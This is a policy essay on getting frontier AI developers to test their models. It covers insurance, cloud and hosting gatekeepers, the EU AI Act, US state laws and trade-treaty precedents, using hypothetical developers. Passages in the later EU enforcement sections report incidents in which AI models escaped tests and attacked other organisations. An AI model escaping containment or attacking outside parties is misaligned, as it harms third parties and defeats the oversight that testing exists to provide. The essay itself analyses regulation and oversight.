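An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skips tests, or charge it more. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer uses safety ratings when it sets premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could have a similar effect on AI developers.

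Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. The insurer can inspect the company, set conditions, fund safety research, base premiums on risk and leave the company to pay part of each claim.

Suppose J has $20 million in assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident. J can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $400,000 a year. A $2 million test would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $40,000, so J would have to spend $2 million to save $360,000. Trout calls this problem judgment-proofness.

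Now suppose J must insure against the full $1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims. J's yearly premium is $20 million without the test and $2 million with it, so the $2 million test saves J $18 million in premiums. If the policy covers only $50 million, however, testing lowers the premium by $900,000, so J again has no financial reason to test.

Even with the test, J would have to pay $4 million a year for the test and the full policy, which is 40% of its $10 million revenue. J wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Some insurers wouldn't want to sell it either, and several have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

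Trout lists several ways in which regulation by insurance has failed:

- Insurers charged too little in order to win customers from one another.
- They didn't do enough to stop policyholders from taking more risks.
- They failed to coordinate with other insurers.
- They encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information that could be used against them in court.

He thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophes that harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers can punish a developer for a product that fails them by cancelling their subscriptions, but a hospital attacked with someone else's model can't. He also expects overconfidence and the race for market share to make developers neglect these catastrophes.

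Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Because it would pay for an accident at any of the major developers, it would have a reason to fund research that made all of them safer. As the only insurer for these risks, it also couldn't lose customers to a competitor with easier standards.

Trout doesn't expect this insurer to appear without a government mandate. The mandate would have to bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, since a developer could otherwise meet the requirement by insuring itself. He also warns against a broad mandate that allows shallow cover. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. The company has a commercial interest in the idea, although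 it didn't fund his research.

### Where gatekeepers lose control

A gatekeeper has the least power over weights that are already public. A hosting site can remove its copy and a cloud provider can ban customers from running the model, but people with their own hardware can keep using it.

Large developers may need fewer suppliers than small ones. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no outside cloud provider could stop it from training a model. The influence of chip and cloud companies also depends on how much computing power a frontier model requires. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, and he says his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the need for it or developers could spread training across many sites.

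A condition that a company places on its sales may also send business to another country. If American cloud providers require tests, a developer may rent from a foreign provider instead. Similarly, a buyer that Nvidia turns away may turn to Huawei, which makes competing AI chips. A company can refuse only its own sales and can't restrict other companies' exports as a government can.

Some gatekeepers compete with the companies they would judge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop AI models. If D rents from one of them, it might have to show its test results to a rival, which could use a safety rule to delay D's launch. Google faces a similar conflict over certificates, since it runs its own issuer. The web system limits this danger by letting issuers help write the rules, making incident reports public, and allowing no company, including Google, to grant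 an exception to the Baseline Requirements. In AI, an independent laboratory could test the models and give the cloud provider only a certificate.

Gatekeepers may also prefer not to check whether developers follow the norms, because a cloud provider earns more when developers train more models, and a model host attracts more visitors when it publishes more of them. Cloud providers might worry less about losing customers if they all adopted the same condition. But an agreement to refuse uncertified developers could break competition law, so it is safer for each provider to decide alone.

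### Applying the test to the ten developers

Suppose A, B and C belong to the safety body, while D, E, F and G rent their computing power, and H, I and J publish their weights on a popular hosting site. The table shows how the test applies to each possible gatekeeper.

| Gatekeeper | Substitutes | Can it see a breach? | Can it withdraw? | Does it gain? | Outsiders it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
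| Chip maker | Few | Poorly, after the sale | Only future chips | No, it loses sales | Those that need new chips |
| Cloud provider | Several | Partly | Quickly | Only if customers stay | D to G |
| Hosting site | Many | Yes, if it checks files | Only future downloads | Little | H, perhaps I |
| App store | Few on phones, many elsewhere | Only with a certificate | Quickly | Little | Those with phone apps |
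| Large customers | Many, unless most agree | Only with a certificate | When contracts allow | Yes, if they fear harm | D to G |
| Insurer | Few | Through inspections | Usually at renewal | Yes, it pays fewer claims | Those that need cover |

The cloud provider looks like the best place to start with D, but it could lose money by making testing a condition of service. Suppose it makes $10 million a year in profit from D and would lose $100 million if D caused a serious accident using its servers. If D stays and tests, the yearly risk of such an accident falls from 2% to 0.2%, which saves the provider an expected $1.8 million a year. If D leaves, the provider avoids $2 million a year in expected losses but gives up the $10 million in profit. The condition is worthwhile for the provider only if the chance that D leaves is below about 18%.

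If every developer starts with a 2% risk, the yearly chance of an accident falls from 13.7% to 7.2% when D, E, F and G all accept the cloud provider's condition. If D and E instead move to a provider without that condition, the chance falls only to 10.5%. Large customers could preserve much of the larger reduction by requiring the same certificate, because D and E can change cloud providers more easily than they can replace all their customers.

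Now suppose the hosting site also requires tests. H complies because it wants the site's audience, I moves to a foreign host, and J uses a file-sharing network. With D to G still bound, the chance of an accident falls from 7.2% to 5.5%. If the open-weight developers are the riskiest, binding H lowers the chance more, from 14.6% to 10.5%.

The least careful developer determines how easy misuse is, so the hosting site's condition may do almost nothing to prevent misuse until it also covers I and J. J earns nothing from the hosting site, sells to no hospital and has no insurance. It still needs computing power to train its next model, and a chip maker or cloud provider might require testing before supplying it. But if J owns enough chips, or can rent them abroad, none of these private gatekeepers can make it test.

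## Reaching outsiders through law and treaties

A government can make J test its models as long as J works within the government's territory, even if J depends on no supplier or customer. Legislatures seldom write technical rules from scratch, and often attach legal consequences to a norm that a private or voluntary body has written. They can do this in at least three ways.

### Making membership compulsory

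In 1938, Congress allowed American securities dealers to form an association that would discipline its own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Membership was voluntary, but Congress let the association forbid members to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so a dealer who stayed out paid the same prices as the public.

Some dealers still stayed out, so the SEC had to regulate them itself. In 1983, Congress ended this arrangement by requiring nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

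FINRA accepts public supervision in return for compulsory membership. The SEC approves most of its rules and hears appeals from firms it rejects or punishes. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A, B and C couldn't offer J this kind of supervision, because no public authority oversees a private club.

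Compulsory membership doesn't make a body effective. Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran an enormous fraud, mostly through an advisory business that FINRA said was outside its powers.

Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body would follow the brokers' path more quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. It warns that an industry-funded body could end up like the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but those governors' own conflicts of interest can change over time.

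A law could also guarantee access to the models. Developers currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time. SAFA, the planned body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, is at roughly the same stage as the brokers' association was in 1938, except that Congress hasn't given it any powers.

### Giving a standard legal effect

The European Union often gives legal weight to a standard without changing who belongs to the body that wrote it. A law on toys, for example, sets essential safety requirements. The European Commission then asks a standards body to work out the details, such as how to test for small parts that could choke a child. If the Commission accepts the text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

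A toy that meets the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so inspectors must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may prove that its toy is safe in some other way, but it must then supply all the evidence itself.

The EU's AI Act uses the same method, so the law depends on a committee finishing its work. After the European AI committee missed its deadline, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending law gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, which is sensible because a company that dislikes a law would otherwise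 have a reason to slow down the committee.

### A voluntary code beside a binding law

A different part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

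The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains one way to meet these duties. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Office of Cyprus) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes the code as a way to show compliance until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later.

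The law applies to a company whether or not it signs the code, and signing is one way to prove compliance. This addresses some of the objections to private norms, because a legislature created the duty and a developer that distrusts the code's authors can prove compliance another way.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on the first day. In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories and still included all the large companies Euronews had named, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic is also on the list. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories.

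Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories. xAI, which had called the copyright provisions an overreach, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. If the code had been a single package, xAI might have refused the safety rules as well.

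Developers who publish their models' weights still have the main safety duties under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the exemption excludes models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta would therefore gain little from the exemption by publishing a frontier model's weights.

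### What refusing the code has cost

Meta could expect closer supervision. The law firm Paul, Weiss concluded from the European Commission's guidelines that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information and demands for access to evaluate their models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has to tell the Commission how it intends to comply.

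These were only expectations until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million. For J it would be €15 million, more than J earns in a year, although fines have to be proportionate.

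The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so it isn't clear whether Meta was among them. The second set suggests that companies may draw more scrutiny by not engaging with the office than by declining to sign the code.

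OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that have faced the most visible pressure, are both signatories. In October, the Commission asked them about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

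By early December, there were no reports that the Commission had used these powers to fine any developer of general-purpose models or remove a model from the market. So developers that refused to sign have faced no visible penalty, and signing hasn't protected anyone whose models caused an incident. But four months is a short time, and the Commission can't enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

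The AI Office may also struggle to supervise many companies at once. Stan (2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* warns that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own reports, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Without that capacity, a developer outside the code could send the Commission a reassuring plan and test very little.

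### Who the American state laws cover

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills for audits, testing before release and powers to shut models down, but none has passed, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Some states have acted before Congress.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. Smaller developers still have to report critical safety incidents.

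New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The original bill would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power, but the final version uses training size and revenue, as California does. Illinois adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Each state has its own definitions, so a company exempt in one state may be covered in another.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the costs that critics of "regulatory capture" worry about, but it also leaves out some developers whose conduct may matter most. Suppose only A to E earn more than $500 million, and the law cuts their risk as much as the testing norm would. If all ten developers start with equal risk, the yearly chance of an accident falls from 18.3% to 10.5%. If the open-weight developers are the riskiest, it falls only from 17.2% to 15.3%. Both estimates are generous, because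 California's law mainly requires developers to publish and report, and lets them write their own frameworks.

Thresholds based on training also miss some models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the EU and the California figures. Belfield accepts that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but notes that governments often learn this only after training, or even after release. The size of a training run gives a rough warning earlier. A law could use it to decide who must test first, then extend stricter duties to any model that turns out to be dangerous, however small its training run or its developer's revenue.

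### Treaties and the states that stay out

A national law can cover foreign developers that sell to customers in that country, but it is hard to enforce against a developer that works, sells and keeps its money elsewhere. Governments can try to close this gap with a treaty, but states can stay outside it. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that hasn't consented to it. Kant also thought that nobody could force states into a common legal order.

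The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but it follows much of the text because it regards those parts as customary law, which can bind states that haven't joined a treaty. Customary law usually requires widespread practice, often over many years, and it may not bind a state that objects consistently from the start. AI developers could release several generations of models before a custom formed.

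The parties to a treaty can still decide how they treat an outsider's goods, ships, fishing vessels or banks. Four international arrangements have relied on this, with different results.

### Refusing to trade: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the rules anyway, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct as well as its membership.

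The Montreal Protocol restricted imports of products containing ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so a country that sold appliances abroad had reason to worry about losing its customers. South Korea joined in 1992. The parties also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay to replace the chemicals, and China and India joined within two years. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

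It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed, because the fund also helped, developing countries had extra time, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs sooner than many had expected. Like a climate club's tariffs, the limits were meant as a threat, and the parties seldom had to use them because so many countries joined.

One part of the plan failed in a way that matters for AI. The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993, they decided this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can't tell from a finished circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with CFCs.

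### Treating every ship alike: MARPOL

MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, dates from 1973 and 1978. Article 5 requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than ships from parties. If a tanker enters a Dutch port, inspectors can apply the treaty's requirements to it even if its country of registration never joined. The owner can avoid those requirements only by staying away from every party's ports, which would hurt its business.

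States with about 99% of the world's merchant tonnage now belong to MARPOL. Tankers spilled more than seven tonnes of oil about 79 times a year in the 1970s and about six times a year in the 2010s. Better navigation and stricter liability laws probably account for some of the decline.

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), compared two kinds of rule against deliberate oil pollution. Tanker crews often ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. But nearly all owners obeyed the rules that required them to install certain equipment. Inspectors could see the equipment in port, and a ship couldn't get its certificates without it. A rule for AI models should likewise require something a customer's government can check, such as a test certificate from an independent laboratory, rather than a promise about what happens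 inside the developer's offices.

### Reserving the catch: the Fish Stocks Agreement

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers fish that cross national boundaries or live on the high seas. Regional organisations set catch limits, and under article 8 only states that join the relevant organisation or agree to follow its limits may fish the stock. Any state with a real interest in the fishery may join, so rich fishing nations cannot keep the others out.

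The rule's weakness is that it is itself part of a treaty. About half the world's states are parties, and a state outside both the agreement and the regional organisation can say that it never accepted the restriction. Owners can register their vessels in such a state. China, which has the largest distant-water fleet, signed the agreement in 1996 but did not become a party in the following decades, although it belongs to several of the regional organisations.

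The results have been disappointing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classed about 38% of the marine stocks it assessed as overfished in 2021, up from 10% in 1974. Those figures include coastal fish that the agreement doesn't cover, so they are only a rough guide to its results.

Controls work better when outsiders need to sell their catch to members. Since 2000, members of the organisation that manages fishing around Antarctica have required documents showing where each shipment of toothfish came from. The estimated illegal catch there fell by more than 90% from its peak in the late 1990s to the end of the 2000s, though naval patrols also helped.

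### Blacklisting: the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes recommendations against money laundering, but they aren't a treaty. In 2000 and 2001, the FATF reviewed 47 countries and territories outside its membership and publicly listed 23 of them as "non-cooperative". Its members told their banks to take extra care with customers in those places and threatened stronger measures.

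The FATF used those stronger measures against only three of the 23: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. For a small financial centre, the prospect of foreign banks refusing its business was enough to prompt reform. All 23 changed their laws or practices enough to get off the list, and Myanmar was the last to leave, in October 2006.

Changing a law doesn't necessarily change what people do. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Firms in tax havens followed the rules on checking identity more often than firms in rich countries, many of them FATF members. The blacklist may have changed how outsiders behaved, but FATF members hadn't dealt with the same problem at home.

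The list was also unpopular because the FATF judged outsiders by criteria they hadn't helped write, much as the dominant agency in Nozick's story judged the independents. The FATF stopped adding countries in 2002 and later adopted a process that also reviews members.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each government enforced them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Each government would still supervise its own developers.

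States would give the certificate its value by refusing goods from uncertified countries if AI was part of the supply chain. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. If J's government lost its certificate because it let J publish untested models, other companies in the country would suffer and might press the government to act.

The import ban has the circuit-board problem on a much larger scale. A car maker might use AI to design a door handle, answer customers' emails and schedule deliveries, and the finished car would look the same as one made without AI. A ban could cover almost every product from an uncertified country, or only AI services and products that contain a model. The narrower version is easier to enforce but gives the country less reason to comply.

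Chips suit trade restrictions because they are physical goods that few companies make. Belfield would make access to them the main incentive for countries to regulate frontier AI. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. A registry would give each chip an identity, and inspectors would check at random that chips hadn't gone elsewhere. He expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and many existing chips are not in any registry.

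### Conditional access to a market

Governments could begin with a smaller step. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, October 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join with the EU and admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept testing before deployment and independent audits. It suggests preparing an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

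There is some political support. Twenty countries and the EU issued a joint statement that month calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led it, that Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, and that the UK didn't. The statement only called for action, and none of these governments has yet closed its market to an untested model because of it.

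This is closest to MARPOL. A company from a non-party gets the same treatment as any other, and its own government doesn't have to agree. If A earns $4 billion of its $20 billion annual revenue in the coalition, it would hardly give that up to avoid a $2 million test. Even a month without any sales there would cost A about $333 million, and in practice it could keep selling its older models while it waited.

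The condition may not make the coalition safer, though. A could release its new model in the United States straight away and sell it in Finland after the test. Finnish hospitals would buy a tested product, but an attacker elsewhere could already be using the untested one against them. The coalition could instead refuse to deal with any company that releases an untested model anywhere in the world. That would protect the hospitals better but bring the coalition into conflict with the governments of other markets.

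The EU's AI Act might never reach accidents that happen before a model goes on sale. The incidents that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all began in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act won't be applied during testing but will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers dispute this reading. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply only after the damage had begun.

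### If the United States and China stay out

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that seeking leverage over the two great powers is unrealistic, and that safety advocates should help middle powers use AI safely instead. He accepts that a condition on market access formally covers only sales. But companies can't easily build a wholly separate product for one market, so the condition would also affect how they develop their models, and their home governments would probably see it as interference.

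A coalition and the outsiders it wants to bind depend on each other. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* estimates that the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. A coalition that shut out American models might lose the tools its hospitals use to find security flaws. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, an AI policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The US government, by contrast, had just halted the release of an Anthropic model, according to the same article.

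Middle powers control some supplies that the great powers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. But the Netherlands and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so withholding these supplies over AI testing would be very risky for them.

If both great powers stay out, certification will have even less effect than conditions on market access. The coalition would have to refuse certificates to its largest trading partners and then ban their goods, or issue certificates that those countries hadn't earned. The FATF frightened small financial centres, but that is little evidence of how a blacklist would work against the United States or China. A condition on market access can at least start without the two powers, because their companies can accept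 it even if their governments object.

Ryan draws a different lesson from nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections that support it included rivals from the beginning, and he wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the authority to certify AI systems. Such a body would be more legitimate, but a great power could delay it for years. The coalition could start with its own market and let any country join on the same terms.

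### Trade law and retaliation

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to treat imports from one member worse than those from another, but allow exceptions, including for measures needed to protect human life. The most useful precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it worked, because the United States had insisted on essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others.

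The United States then agreed to accept programmes that protected turtles equally well, and kept trying to negotiate. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. A coalition that wants its testing rule to survive a legal challenge should therefore offer to negotiate with every affected country, accept tests that are as effective as its own, and apply the rule to its own developers. A condition on each model should be easier to defend than a ban on a whole country, because it would still let a careful developer in an uncertified country sell. Much of the AI trade is in services, which come under a separate agreement with similar exceptions, but how a tribunal would apply those exceptions is less certain.

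Winning a legal case may not matter much. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that objects can also retaliate. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A coalition can withstand retaliation better than one country can, provided its members agree in advance to share the cost.

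### Weights that never enter a port

MARPOL works because ships eventually have to dock. J can publish its weights from a country outside the coalition without having a customer, an office or a bank account inside it, and anyone can then copy the file. The AI Act can apply if J makes the model available in the EU, but the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. J could also use its licence to forbid Europeans from using the model. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market becomes responsible for the model. This protects buyers of the product but does nothing about an attacker who ignores the licence.

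If national laws and market conditions bind the other nine developers but not J, the yearly chance of an accident is still 6.3% in the version of the industry where the open-weight developers are riskiest, compared with 1.8% if J were bound too. The risk of deliberate misuse might hardly fall.

Only J's own government can reliably stop it from publishing the weights. The coalition could offer that government help with the cost of complying, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for developing countries. It could pay for J's $2 million test, give the country's researchers access to a shared laboratory, or sell the government advanced chips on condition that it regulates what developers do with them. The offer has to reach the government before J publishes.
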